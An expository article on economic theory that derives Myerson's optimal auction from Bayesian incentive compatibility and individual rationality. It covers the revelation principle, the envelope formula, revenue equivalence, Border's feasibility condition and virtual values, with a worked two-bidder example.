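# Deriving optimal auctions from Bayesian incentive compatibility and individual rationality: Myerson's method, for one sale and over time

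## The seller's problem, truthful reporting and voluntary participation

In economic theory, optimal auction design is the study of which rules of sale earn a seller the most when the seller does not know what the buyers would pay. It belongs to mechanism design, which covers how to choose the rules of a game for self-interested players with private information. In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson derived the central result in optimal auction design, the best possible auction of a single object.

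There are infinitely many possible auctions. A seller can take open or sealed bids, charge for entry, make losers pay, hold several rounds or draw lots among the top bidders. Comparing such rules one at a time would never show that one was the best of all. Myerson's method starts instead from two requirements that any workable rule must meet. Bidders must find it in their interest to reveal what they know (Bayesian incentive compatibility) and worth their while to take part (individual rationality). Together with the fact that there is only one object to sell, these requirements determine what a seller can achieve.

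### Origins

Game theory began with zero-sum contests, in which one player's gain is another's loss. An auction is not zero-sum, because moving an object to someone who values it more creates value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the 2020 economics prize (2020) says John Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis made rigorous analysis of auctions possible by extending the theory beyond zero-sum games. Analyzing auctions with private information required further work by William Vickrey and John Harsanyi.

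Vickrey's 1961 paper, *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, treated each bidder's value as a draw from a probability distribution that everyone knows. Vickrey also proposed the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. He mainly wanted the object to go to whoever valued it most, and the search for the most profitable rule came later.

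That search needed a way to handle all rules at once, which came from combining incentive compatibility with the revelation principle. Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, and his version required honesty to be best for each participant whatever the others did. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, studied the version for people who are uncertain about one another's information. The revelation principle reduces the study of all mechanisms to the study of those in which participants report honestly. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated a first version in 1973, and several researchers then independently extended it to games of incomplete information. Myerson was one of them, in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*, a 1977 working paper published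 in a journal in 1979.

The derivation here follows Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) because it covers bidders who differ from one another and rules that sometimes pass over the highest bidder. Riley and Samuelson's *Optimal Auctions* (1981) reached much of the same conclusion by a shorter route. They considered only auctions that treat alike bidders equally and sell to the highest bidder, and they report learning of Myerson's "much more technically demanding" paper after deriving their main result.

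### The model

A seller has one object and faces n bidders. Bidder i's type, tᵢ, is the most that i would pay for the object. Bidder i knows tᵢ, but the seller and the other bidders know only its distribution Fᵢ, where Fᵢ(z) is the probability that tᵢ is z or less. tᵢ lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, and its density fᵢ (the slope of Fᵢ) is positive everywhere between them. Everyone knows the seller's own value for the object, t₀.

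The derivation relies heavily on three assumptions. Bidders' values are independent, so one bidder's value gives no information about another's. Everyone is risk neutral, meaning that they care only about averages, so a half chance of an object worth 80, for an average payment of 10, is worth 30. Values are also private, so learning what a rival would pay would not change what the object is worth to a bidder. In Myerson's example of a painting, values are private if bidders differ only in how much they enjoy looking at it, but not if one of them may know that it is a copy. Myerson's paper allows for a limited form of values that are not private, which the derivation here sets aside.

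All the calculations use the same example. There are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the seller has no use for the object, so t₀ = 0. The chance that a given bidder's value is below z is then z/100.

In a direct mechanism, the seller announces the rules, then asks all bidders to report their types confidentially and at the same time. For each list of reports t, the rules set pᵢ(t), the probability that bidder i gets the object, and xᵢ(t), the amount i pays on average. The seller may charge a losing bidder, and xᵢ may be negative, in which case the seller pays the bidder.

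A bidder who is deciding what to report knows tᵢ and has to average over the rest. Three averages are enough to describe the bidder's position when everyone reports honestly. The interim winning probability Qᵢ(tᵢ) is the average of pᵢ over the possible types of the other bidders, and the interim payment Xᵢ(tᵢ) is the same average of xᵢ. The interim payoff is what remains:

Uᵢ(tᵢ) = tᵢ Qᵢ(tᵢ) − Xᵢ(tᵢ)

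In the running example's second-price auction, a bidder whose value is 80 wins when the rival's value is lower. This happens with probability 0.8, so Q(80) = 0.8. The winner pays the rival's value, which is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80 and averages 40. The bidder's expected payment is 0.8 × 40 = 32, and the expected payoff is 0.8 × 80 − 32 = 32. For a general value t, the same steps give Q(t) = t/100 and U(t) = t²/200.

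### The constraints

The first restriction is arithmetic. There is one object, so for every list of reports t the winning probabilities obey

pᵢ(t) ≥ 0 and p₁(t) + … + pₙ(t) ≤ 1

The sum may fall short of 1 because the seller is free to keep the object.

Next comes participation. A bidder who stays away gets nothing and pays nothing, so individual rationality requires

Uᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ 0 for every bidder i and every type tᵢ

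Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) concerns lies. A bidder of type tᵢ who reports sᵢ gets the winning chance and the payment meant for type sᵢ, while the object is still worth tᵢ to that bidder. If the others report honestly, the lie must not pay:

Uᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ tᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ) − Xᵢ(sᵢ) for every bidder i and all types tᵢ and sᵢ

If the bidder with value 80 reports 60 in the second-price auction, the probability of winning falls to 0.6 and the average payment after a win is 30. The expected gain is 0.6 × (80 − 30) = 30, less than the 32 from reporting truthfully. Reporting 100 guarantees a win at an average price of 50, so the expected gain is also 30.

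A mechanism is feasible if it satisfies all of these conditions. The seller's problem is to choose, among the feasible mechanisms, the one with the highest expected value of

x₁(t) + … + xₙ(t) + t₀ × (1 − p₁(t) − … − pₙ(t))

which is total payments plus the worth of the object in the cases where the seller keeps it.

Dropping either behavioural constraint would make the problem trivial. If bidders always told the truth, the seller could sell to the highest bidder at exactly the reported value and leave nobody any gain, as the dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* points out when it introduces participation on its own. Under that rule, though, the bidder with value 80 gains nothing by reporting truthfully, while a report of 40 against an honest rival wins with probability 0.4 and yields a profit of 40, for an expected gain of 16. If the seller could instead compel people to take part, a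 second-price auction with a compulsory fee of a million per bidder would be very profitable. Bidders would still do best to report truthfully because the fee does not depend on the report, so only the participation constraint rules this auction out.

The two constraints can also prevent trades that would benefit both sides. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example in which an object is worth 0 or 80 to its owner and 20 or 100 to a buyer, each with probability one half. If a mediator has them trade whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, at a price halfway between the two reports, an owner with value 0 expects 30 from reporting truthfully and 45 from claiming 80, so the owner would lie. The best feasible plan that treats the two sides alike makes trade less likely when only one side is eager (an owner with value 0 or a buyer with value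 100), and they miss a worthwhile trade one time in twelve. A revenue-seeking seller will have further reasons to forgo worthwhile trades.

### Stronger and weaker versions

BIC requires that truthful reporting be best for a bidder on average, given that the others report truthfully. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires that it be best whatever the others report. The second-price auction satisfies this stronger condition. As Vickrey explained, a bidder's own bid determines only whether she wins, and someone else's bid sets the price. Bidding below her value can therefore only forfeit profitable wins, and bidding above it can only add wins at a loss.

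The participation condition also has different versions, depending on what bidders know when they decide whether to join. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, drew the same kind of distinction for efficiency, whose meaning depends on the stage at which welfare is evaluated. The condition Uᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ 0 is the interim version, in which bidders know their own types but not the others'. Individual rationality will mean this version unless otherwise stated.

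Ex post participation requires that no honest bidder ends up worse off once all the reports are in. The second-price auction satisfies it. Charging the bidder with value 80 a fee of 32, win or lose, would leave the interim payoff at 32 but violate ex post participation, because the bidder would sometimes lose and still pay 32.

Ex ante participation applies to bidders who must decide before they learn their types, and it requires only that the average of Uᵢ(tᵢ) over all types be at least zero. *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes its natural setting, in which the parties are equally informed when they sign a contract and one side learns something afterwards. The seller must then satisfy one participation constraint per bidder instead of one for every type, which is a much weaker requirement. The ex ante constraint appears again, together with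 truthfulness at several dates, when bidders learn their values over time.

### Why honest mechanisms are enough

So far the constraints apply only to direct mechanisms, and real auctions seldom ask anyone for a type. The revelation principle closes the gap: for any auction and any equilibrium of it, some feasible direct mechanism gives the seller and every bidder the same expected payoffs. (An equilibrium here is a set of plans, one for each bidder, saying what to do at each possible value, such that nobody gains by changing plan alone.)

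The proof starts with any auction and an equilibrium in which bidders take part willingly. The seller instead asks bidders to report their types, looks up what each bidder's equilibrium plan prescribes for the reported type, and carries out the result the original auction would have produced from those actions. If a bidder of type t could gain by reporting s, the same bidder could have gained in the original auction by acting as type s acts, so the plans would not have been an equilibrium. In Myerson's phrase, the bidder would have gained by "lying to himself". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism. It leads to the same winner and payments as before, and bidders who were willing to take part still are. *Mechanism Design* compares the arrangement to eBay's proxy agents, which bid on a user's behalf once the user has entered a limit.

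Vickrey showed that in a first-price auction, where the winner pays the winning bid, two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 100 each bid half their value in equilibrium. The corresponding direct mechanism gives the object to the bidder with the higher report and charges half of that report. If the rival reports truthfully, a bidder with value 80 who reports s wins with probability s/100 and pays s/2 after winning, so the expected payoff is (s/100) × (80 − s/2). This is largest at s = 80, where it equals 32. Truthful reporting is optimal because the mechanism already halves the report, as the bidder would have halved the bid. It is not a dominant strategy, though, because a bidder who knew that the rival had reported 30 would report 31 and pay 15.5 instead of 40.

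The principle guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but not that it is the only one, and this limit matters in practice. In the running example, suppose that one bidder in the second-price auction always bids 100 and the other always bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by bidding at least 100 and paying 100, which is never worth it. Neither gains by changing plan, and the seller earns zero. For three or more bidders, *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (2004) shows that any effective minimum price leaves only one equilibrium, but that result does not extend to two bidders. Implementation theory, a separate field that began with work by Eric Maskin in 1977, studies how to design mechanisms with no bad equilibria. Myerson's derivation assumes, as is usual, that bidders play the honest equilibrium.

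### What the second-price auction leaves behind

In the running example, the seller has no use for the object, so the most it can be worth to anyone is the higher of the two bidders' values. Bidders who take part voluntarily cannot lose on average, so no feasible mechanism can earn more on average than the mean of that higher value. The higher value lies below z with probability (z/100)², which gives a mean of 66.7. *Preliminary notes on auction design* (kcb, 2008) gives the equivalent figure on a scale from 0 to 1.

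The second-price auction earns the lower of the two values. The two values add up to 100 on average, and the higher one averages 66.7, so the lower one averages 33.3. This agrees with Vickrey's general formula for N bidders, 100 × (N − 1)/(N + 1). The first-price auction also earns 33.3 on average, because its winner pays half of the higher value.

Both auctions always give the object to the bidder who values it most, so they create the full expected value of 66.7, but the bidders keep half of it, 16.7 each on average. Setting a minimum price would let the seller capture part of their share, at the risk of no sale, and the seller could also try far more complicated schemes of fees, rebates and lotteries. How much of the bidders' 33.3 can a seller get by any rule under which bidders are willing to take part and to tell the truth?

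## Reducing the constraints to a monotone winning probability and a payoff formula

To find the most that a seller can earn from willing and truthful bidders, one needs a manageable description of every feasible rule. Bayesian incentive compatibility alone imposes one inequality for every pair of types, and there are infinitely many pairs. Myerson reduced the whole set of constraints to four conditions, which he stated as Lemma 2. Let Q, U and X refer to any one bidder, and let a be that bidder's lowest type. A direct mechanism is feasible exactly when, for every bidder,

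- Q(t) never falls as t rises;
- U(t) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵗ Q(r) dr for every type t;
- U(a) ≥ 0;
- for every list of reports, the winning probabilities are at least zero and add up to no more than 1.

The equation is the envelope formula. A bidder of type t gets the lowest type's payoff plus the winning probabilities Q of the types below, integrated from a to t. The one-object condition is the same as in the original problem, so we only need to prove that the other three conditions together are equivalent to truth-telling and participation.

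### From truthful reporting to the payoff formula

A bidder of type t who reports a lower type s gets tQ(s) − X(s). An honest bidder of type s gets U(s) = sQ(s) − X(s) from the same report. The type t bidder therefore gets U(s) + (t − s)Q(s), which is type s's payoff plus an extra t − s whenever the report wins. This step needs independent values, so that both types face the same distribution of rivals' values and a report of s gives them the same chance of winning and the same average payment.

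Type t does not gain by imitating type s if

U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)Q(s)

and type s does not gain by imitating type t if

U(s) ≥ U(t) − (t − s)Q(t)

Put together, the two inequalities trap the difference in payoffs:

(t − s)Q(s) ≤ U(t) − U(s) ≤ (t − s)Q(t)

In the running example's second-price auction, U(80) − U(60) = 32 − 18 = 14, which lies between 20 × 0.6 = 12 and 20 × 0.8 = 16.

The left end of the double inequality cannot exceed the right end, so Q(s) ≤ Q(t), and a higher type never wins less often. The payoff formula comes from cutting the interval from a to t into short, equal steps and applying the double inequality to each. In the second-price auction, going from 0 to 80 in steps of 20 shows that U(80) − U(0) is at least 20 × (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 24 and at most 20 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) = 40. Steps of 1 narrow the range to between 31.6 and 32.4. In general, the two bounds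 differ by the length of a step times Q(t) − Q(a), which is at most the length of a step. As the steps shrink, both bounds converge to the area under Q from a to t, so U(t) − U(a) equals that area, which is the envelope formula. The argument does not require Q to be continuous, so it still holds when a minimum price makes Q jump.

The teaching notes by kcb present the same result graphically. For a fixed report s, a bidder's expected payoff plotted against their true value t is a straight line with slope Q(s). Honest reporting is optimal when, at each value t, the line for report t is the highest. U is then the upper edge of all these lines, so it is convex, and its slope at t is Q(t). Matching the slope to Q rules out small lies, and convexity extends this to large ones.

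### The converse, and why only the lowest type needs checking

For the converse, suppose that Q never falls and that U obeys the envelope formula. If s is lower than t, then U(t) − U(s) is the area under Q from s to t. This area is at least (t − s)Q(s), because Q is never below Q(s) on that interval. Hence U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)Q(s), where the right side is type t's payoff from reporting s, so t does not gain by reporting s. If s is higher than t, the area from t to s is at most (s − t)Q(s), because Q never exceeds Q(s) there. Then U(t) ≥ U(s) − (s − t)Q(s), so t does not gain by reporting s in this case either.

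Winning probabilities are never negative, so by the envelope formula U never falls as the type rises. If the lowest type is willing to take part, every type is. This assumes that staying out is worth the same, zero, to every type. A high-value bidder with a good alternative elsewhere might refuse terms that a low-value bidder accepts, and the seller would then have to check other types too.

A seller who wants revenue will set U(a) = 0, because every unit left to the lowest type goes to all the other types as well. What remains of U(t) is the information rent, the payoff a bidder keeps because the seller does not know the bidder's type. Payments follow from the definition of U:

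X(t) = tQ(t) − U(a) − ∫ₐᵗ Q(r) dr

Suppose that the seller in the running example sets a reserve price of 50 in the second-price auction. A bidder with a value below 50 never wins. A bidder with a higher value t wins when the rival's value is lower, so Q(t) = t/100 as before. The area under Q now starts at 50:

U(t) = (t² − 2500)/200 for t above 50

With the reserve, a bidder with value 100 keeps 37.5 on average instead of 50, and a bidder with value 80 keeps 19.5 instead of 32. The bidder with value 100 always wins, so that bidder's average payment must be 100 − 37.5 = 62.5. Calculating the payment directly gives the same result. Half the time the rival's value is below 50 and the price is 50; otherwise the price averages 75.

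### Revenue equivalence

Once the seller has chosen who wins for each list of values and what payoff each bidder's lowest type receives, the payoff formula determines every type's average payment. Two auctions therefore earn the seller the same revenue on average if they award the object in the same way for every list of values and give each bidder's lowest type the same payoff. This result is the revenue equivalence theorem, and it explains why the first-price and second-price auctions both earned 33.3 in the running example.

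The theorem also gives equilibrium bids directly, as Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2020) point out for first-price auctions in *Learning in repeated auctions*. With no reserve, a bidder of value 80 must pay 32 on average in any auction where the higher value wins and a bidder of value 0 has an expected payoff of 0. In a first-price auction, this bidder wins with probability 0.8, so the bid must be 32/0.8 = 40. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, it must be 32. With a reserve of 50, the bidder's expected payoff is 19.5, so the average payment is 0.8 × 80 − 19.5 = 44.5 and the first-price bid rises to 44.5/0.8 = 55.6.

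An entry fee can replace a reserve price. Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction without a reserve but, once bidders know their values, charges 25 to anyone who bids. A bidder with value 50 wins only if the rival stays out, which happens half the time, and then pays nothing beyond the fee. The expected gain is 0.5 × 50 = 25, which just covers the fee, so bidders enter when their values exceed 50. The winners are the same as under a reserve of 50 and the lowest type again gets zero, so the revenue is the same. A bidder with value 100 pays the fee of 25 plus an average of 0.5 × 75 = 37.5, which again comes to 62.5.

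The theorem requires independent values, because with correlated values the seller can use side bets to charge types differently. Bidders must be risk neutral, and their values must be private or depend on rivals' information only in the limited way Myerson allowed. Each bidder's possible types must fill an interval, and bidders must play the equilibrium on which the comparison is based.

Bidders need not be alike, but if they differ, the requirement that two auctions "award the object in the same way" is hard to satisfy. In a first-price auction, bidders who differ shade their bids by different amounts, so the object sometimes goes to someone other than the bidder who values it most. This never happens in a second-price auction with honest bidders, so the two formats can earn different amounts. Nedelec and colleagues explain that finding the first-price bids in such cases requires solving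 a system of linked differential equations, which is difficult even numerically.

### When bidders commit before knowing their values

Everything so far has used the interim participation condition. If bidders must sign up before they know their values, the weaker ex ante condition replaces it, and only a bidder's average payoff over all types matters. McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Auctions with Entry*, write this average for alike bidders in an auction that the highest value wins. In the present notation, and for any Q, it is

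average payoff = U(a) + ∫ Q(t)(1 − F(t)) dt

with the integral running over all types. The factor 1 − F(t) appears because winning chances given to type t raise the payoffs of all the types above t, and 1 − F(t) is the share of types that lie above.

For the second-price auction in the running example, the integral comes to 16.7. If the seller charges each bidder an entry fee of 16.7 before the bidders learn their values, they are just willing to sign. The auction still gives the object to the bidder with the higher value and earns 33.3, and the two fees add another 33.3, so the seller collects the entire 66.7. Truthfulness doesn't reduce the seller's expected revenue here, because the fees recover in advance the information rents that the bidders expect to earn in the auction.

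The same fee raises much less revenue once bidders know their values. If everyone entered, a bidder with value t would gain t²/200 from the auction before paying the fee, so anyone with a value below 57.7 would rather stay out. Their absence makes entry more attractive to the rest, since a lone bidder pays nothing beyond the fee, and the cutoff settles at 40.8. A bidder with that value wins only if the rival stays out, so the expected gain is 40.8 × 0.408, or 16.7, which equals the fee. The seller then earns 40.9 on average instead of 66.7, and the timing of the participation decision affects revenue more than any improvement in the bidding rules could.

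McAfee and McMillan studied a market in which the early date arises naturally. Any number of potential bidders can enter, and each pays a fixed cost to learn what the object is worth to them. Bidders keep entering until their expected profit just covers this cost, so the seller receives the winner's value minus everyone's entry costs. A reserve above the seller's own value would prevent worthwhile trades without taking anything from bidders, who break even anyway. McAfee and McMillan also found that an ordinary first-price auction, which leaves the lowest types with nothing, attracts the number of bidders best for the seller. Because the number of bidders must be a whole number, those who enter may still expect slightly more than their entry cost. The seller can collect this surplus only by charging a fee before bidders know their values, for example before they inspect the item.

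### Which winning probabilities one object can supply

Bidders' incentives depend only on Q, so the seller can choose Q directly instead of the underlying rule p, provided that some p can produce that Q. Not every increasing Q meets this condition, because there is only one object. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2013), in *Generalized Reduced-Form Auctions*, credit Maskin and Riley with the first use of this approach in 1984. Choosing Q directly helps when bidders have limited budgets, for instance, because the envelope formula converts a cap on average payments into a condition on Q.

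For n alike bidders, Steven Matthews conjectured in 1984 which functions are possible, and Border (1991), in *Implementation of Reduced Form Auctions*, proved the conjecture. A rising Q can come from a single object exactly when, for every threshold z,

n ∫ Q(r) f(r) dr ≤ 1 − F(z)ⁿ

with the integral running from z to the highest type. The left side is the probability that the object goes to a bidder whose value is above z. The right side is the probability that there is such a bidder. The object cannot go to someone who does not exist, so the condition is plainly necessary.

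With two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 100, "the higher value wins" has Q(r) = r/100. Both sides equal 1 − (z/100)², so the condition holds with equality at every threshold z. *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that equality means the object always goes to a bidder above the threshold if there is one. A rule under which every type above 50 wins for certain fails the condition. At z = 50 the left side is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, but the probability that at least one value exceeds 50 is only 3/4. No auction can implement this rule, because one bidder has to lose when both are above 50. With a reserve price of 50, the condition holds with strict inequality at low thresholds. At z = 0 the left side is 3/4 and the right side is 1, and the difference of 1/4 is the probability that the seller keeps the object.

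The condition is also sufficient, though this is much less obvious. Che and colleagues explain it intuitively as a problem of matching supply to demand. Suppose that two bidders each have a low or a high value, with all four pairs of values equally likely. Each pair supplies a quarter of the object, which only the types in that pair can use. Each bidder has the high value half the time, so the two high types together demand ½Q(high) + ½Q(high) = Q(high). Three of the four pairs contain a high value, so Q(high) can be at most 3/4. All the types together demand Q(high) + Q(low), which can be at most 1. By Hall's marriage theorem, everyone in one group can be matched with a compatible partner in another if every set of people in the first group has at least as many compatible partners as members. The same logic shows that if no set of types demands more than the compatible pairs can supply,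 some auction delivers the required winning probabilities. In this example, giving the object to the bidder with the higher value and tossing a coin for ties meets both limits exactly, with Q(high) = 3/4 and Q(low) = 1/4.

Border (2007), in *Reduced form auctions revisited*, extended the result to bidders who differ from one another and have finitely many types. Hart and Reny (2015), in *Implementation of Reduced Form Mechanisms*, gave a simple proof of Matthews's conjecture and restated the condition in terms of second-order stochastic dominance, a standard way to compare how risky two distributions are. Checking every set of types would take far too long when there are many types, but according to *Alea Iacta Est* (2018), it is enough to check the sets of types whose winning probability exceeds some common cutoff.

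Myerson's own derivation does not need Border's condition. It chooses a winner separately for each list of reports, so the one-object limit holds automatically.

### Finitely many types

Myerson observed that the seller's problem becomes a linear programme when the list of possible values is finite. The seller maximises a linear function of the winning probabilities and payments, subject to linear inequalities. Standard software can solve this problem.

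Gaps between types change the payoff formula, however. For neighbouring types t₁ < t₂, truth-telling still requires U(t₂) − U(t₁) to lie between (t₂ − t₁)Q(t₁) and (t₂ − t₁)Q(t₂), but there are no types in between to narrow this range. A revenue-seeking seller picks the lower end. At the optimum, the participation constraint therefore binds for the lowest type, which is indifferent to taking part, and the adjacent downward constraint binds for each higher type, which is indifferent between honesty and imitating the next type down. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) proves, for a related screening problem, that some optimum makes all the adjacent downward constraints bind.

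In an example from Liu and colleagues, a buyer has a value of 1, 10 or 100 and wins with probability 0.05, 0.15 or 0.2 respectively. The best payments for the seller are 0.05, 1.05 and 6.05. The lowest type pays 1 × 0.05 and keeps nothing. The middle type keeps 10 × 0.15 − 1.05 = 0.45, the same as it would get by reporting 1, and the top type keeps 13.95, the same as it would get by reporting 10. But buyers would still report truthfully if the top type paid as little as 1.55, below which the middle type would gain by reporting 100. Since 80% of buyers are of the top type, the average revenue from this buyer could be anywhere from 1.40 to 5 with the same winning probabilities. Revenue equivalence thus fails when there are gaps between types.

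In the same example, when the rival's value is 1, this buyer wins by reporting 1 or 100 but loses by reporting 10. The winning probability rises only on average over the rival's types. That is enough for BIC, but honesty cannot be a dominant strategy.

Yoon (2026) proved in *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions* that, for any finite number of bidders and types, the seller could do no better if bidders were unable to overbid and only the downward constraints applied. The result is not trivial, because without overbidding the winning probability Q may fall as a bidder's value rises. Suppose types with values of 20, 40 and 60 have winning probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. This dip would be impossible if bidders could overbid. It is allowed when they can only underbid, but it saves the seller no rent, because the type with value 60 can imitate the type with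 value 20 and guarantee itself a payoff of at least 40 × 0.5 = 20. In Yoon's version of the envelope formula, rents therefore accumulate according to the highest winning probability reached so far, not the current one.

With one bidder, the seller would raise the middle probability from 0.2 to 0.5. Rents would stay the same, and the middle type would pay 0.3 × 40 = 12 more. With several bidders, that extra winning probability may have to come from a rival who would have paid more for it. John Moore solved the one-bidder case in 1984 and left the case of many bidders open for this reason. Yoon settled it with linear programming duality. Every linear programme of this kind has a dual, a companion problem whose feasible solutions each give an upper bound on the original's value. Yoon took an optimal dual solution for the ordinary auction problem and converted it into a feasible dual solution,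 with the same value, for the problem without overbidding. Revenue without overbidding therefore cannot exceed the optimal revenue with it.

Someone computing an optimal auction can therefore leave out every constraint against overbidding and still get the right revenue. Yoon proves this only for finitely many types and leaves the extension to a continuum of types for future research.

### Diagnosing a proposed auction

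When bidders stay away from a proposed auction or misreport in it, the reduced conditions point to what the seller must change. The first step is to work out Q(t) and U(t) for bidders who report honestly. (If the proposal specifies Q but no rule for picking the winner, it must pass Border's condition before anything else.)

The easiest fault to repair is a negative payoff for the lowest type. Suppose bidders in a second-price auction already know their values and must each pay a fee of 16.7. Q still rises with value and U follows the envelope formula, so those who take part still report honestly. The only fault is that U(0) = −16.7, which is below zero. The seller can refund the fee to everyone, collect it before bidders know their values, or let low types stay away and recalculate Q for those who remain.

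If Q rises but U does not follow the envelope formula, only the payments need to change. For example, if the seller charges the winner the full reported value, honest bidders get a payoff of zero, whereas the formula requires t²/200. Charging the winner half the report satisfies the formula without changing who wins.

No payment rule can make a falling Q incentive compatible. Suppose the seller wants to favour the bidder with the lower value, so that Q(t) = 1 − t/100. To stop type 80 from claiming to be type 20, the seller must charge a report of 20 at least 80 × 0.6 = 48 more than a report of 80. To stop type 20 from claiming to be type 80, the difference must be at most 20 × 0.6 = 12. No payments satisfy both conditions, so the seller has to change who wins.

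This fault is also easy to miss. If the seller still computes payments from the envelope formula, with U(0) = 0, a bidder with value 80 gets a payoff of 48 by reporting honestly and 48.005 by reporting 79, so testing small lies reveals almost nothing wrong. But reporting 0 gives the bidder 80. The honest report is the worst one the bidder could make, even though it satisfies the usual first-order condition for a maximum.

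## Computing virtual values and choosing the winner

Revenue equivalence reduces finding the best auction to finding the best way to pick a winner. Myerson found it by rewriting expected revenue so that payments no longer appear in it.

### From payments to virtual values

Averaged over all types, a bidder's payment X(t) = tQ(t) − U(t) comes to

∫ tQ(t)f(t) dt − ∫ U(t)f(t) dt

with both integrals running from the lowest type a to the highest type b. The first integral is the value the bidder gets from the object and the second is what the bidder keeps, a split that Quint (2023), in *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, uses to introduce the result. By the envelope formula, the second integral equals U(a) plus the average of

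R(t) = ∫ₐᵗ Q(r) dr

This average is awkward to work with, because type t's rent depends on how often every lower type wins. Integration by parts regroups the rents according to the type that causes them. The slope of R is Q and the slope of −(1 − F) is f, so

∫ R(t)f(t) dt = [−R(t)(1 − F(t))]ₐᵇ + ∫ Q(t)(1 − F(t)) dt

The square bracket is zero at both ends, since R(a) = 0 and F(b) = 1. Multiplying and dividing 1 − F(t) by f(t), which is positive everywhere, then gives

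expected payment = ∫ [t − (1 − F(t))/f(t)] Q(t)f(t) dt − U(a)

The expression in square brackets is the virtual value of type t, written V(t) from here on. Writing Q in terms of p and adding up the bidders gives

expected revenue = E[V₁(t₁)p₁(t) + … + Vₙ(tₙ)pₙ(t)] − U₁(a₁) − … − Uₙ(aₙ)

where E stands for the average over all lists of types. In every feasible auction that leaves the lowest types with nothing, good or bad, expected revenue therefore equals the expected virtual value of the winner, counting zero when nobody wins. Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) reaches the same equation by swapping the order of integration, and shows that if honesty is a dominant strategy, it holds for each bidder separately at any fixed list of rivals' reports.

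In the running example, F(t) = t/100 and f(t) = 1/100, so (1 − F(t))/f(t) = 100 − t and

V(t) = t − (100 − t) = 2t − 100

In the second-price auction without a reserve, the winner's value averages 66.7, so their virtual value averages 2 × 66.7 − 100 = 33.3. This equals the revenue found earlier by averaging the lower value.

### The gain from a type and the rent it causes

Suppose a rule in the running example gives a bidder a winning probability of 0.4 for values below 60.5 and 0.5 for values above it, and the seller lowers the cutoff to 59.5. A bidder's value falls between the two cutoffs 1% of the time, and the bidder then wins with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the change creates 0.01 × 0.1 × 60 = 0.06 in extra value. But by the envelope formula, bidders with higher values, about 40% of all bidders, also gain 0.1 each, which costs the seller 0.04. Revenue therefore rises by 0.02,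 a third of the value created, which matches the ratio of the virtual value V(60) = 20 to the value 60.

The fraction (1 − F(t))/f(t) is the share of types above t, who all collect the extra rent, divided by the density of types at t, who create the extra value. Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, describes this as charging lower types for the revenue the seller loses on higher ones. The highest type has no types above it, so its virtual value is its full value. In the running example, a bidder with a value of 0 has a virtual value of −100, because selling to that bidder creates no value and raises the rent of every higher type.

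Averaged over all types, a bidder's virtual value, counted only when the bidder wins, equals the bidder's payment. The two can differ for any particular type. With a reserve of 50, a bidder with a value of 50 has a virtual value of zero but pays 25 on average, and a bidder with a value of 100 has a virtual value of 100 but pays 62.5 on average.

### The rule for picking the winner

Including t₀, the worth of an unsold object, the seller's expected payoff is

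t₀ + E[(V₁(t₁) − t₀)p₁(t) + … + (Vₙ(tₙ) − t₀)pₙ(t)]

If we set aside the requirement that Q never falls, no constraint links different lists of reports, so the seller can maximise the sum separately for each list. The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the seller should put all the probability on the largest term if it is positive. The seller could use lotteries but does not need them, because the best rule is to sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value if it exceeds t₀ and otherwise to keep the object.

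A distribution is regular if its virtual value rises with the value. When every bidder's distribution is regular, the rule that maximises revenue without the monotonicity constraint also satisfies that constraint, so it is still the best rule when the constraint is imposed. A bidder who raises a report raises their own virtual value and leaves the rivals' virtual values unchanged, so a higher report never makes a winner lose. For each list of rivals' reports, the probability of winning therefore never falls as the bidder's report rises, and neither does its average Q. Because this holds for each list and not only on average, suitable payments can even make honesty a dominant strategy.

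Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are all regular. With exponential values, the rent term equals the mean for every type, so the virtual value is the value minus the mean. A distribution with two separate humps is usually not regular, and the seller then has to iron the virtual values before ranking bidders. A second-price auction with a reserve can be optimal even without regularity. In the main example of *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026), the virtual value first falls and then rises, but it falls only where it is negative. The seller excludes buyers with negative virtual values anyway, so the auction is still optimal.

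### The best auction in the running example

Both bidders have the same virtual value function, 2t − 100, so the bidder with the higher value also has the higher virtual value. A bidder's virtual value is positive when their value exceeds 50. The optimal auction therefore sells to the higher bidder if their value is above 50, as does a second-price auction with a reserve of 50. Myerson describes the reserve as a bid that the seller submits. In *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, Roughgarden (2016) remarks on how ordinary it is that the best of all possible rules is roughly an eBay auction with the right opening bid.

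Three cases give the revenue. With probability 1/4 both values are below 50 and the seller gets nothing. With probability 1/2 exactly one is above 50, and that bidder pays 50. With probability 1/4 both are above, and the lower of them averages 66.7. The total is

½ × 50 + ¼ × 66.7 = 41.7

The seller can capture a quarter of the bidders' 33.3, which raises revenue from 33.3 to 41.7, and no feasible rule does better. The bidders keep 16.7 between them, half of what they had. The remaining 8.3 is lost because a quarter of the time the seller keeps an object that it does not value but some bidder would have paid for. The higher value in those cases averages 33.3.

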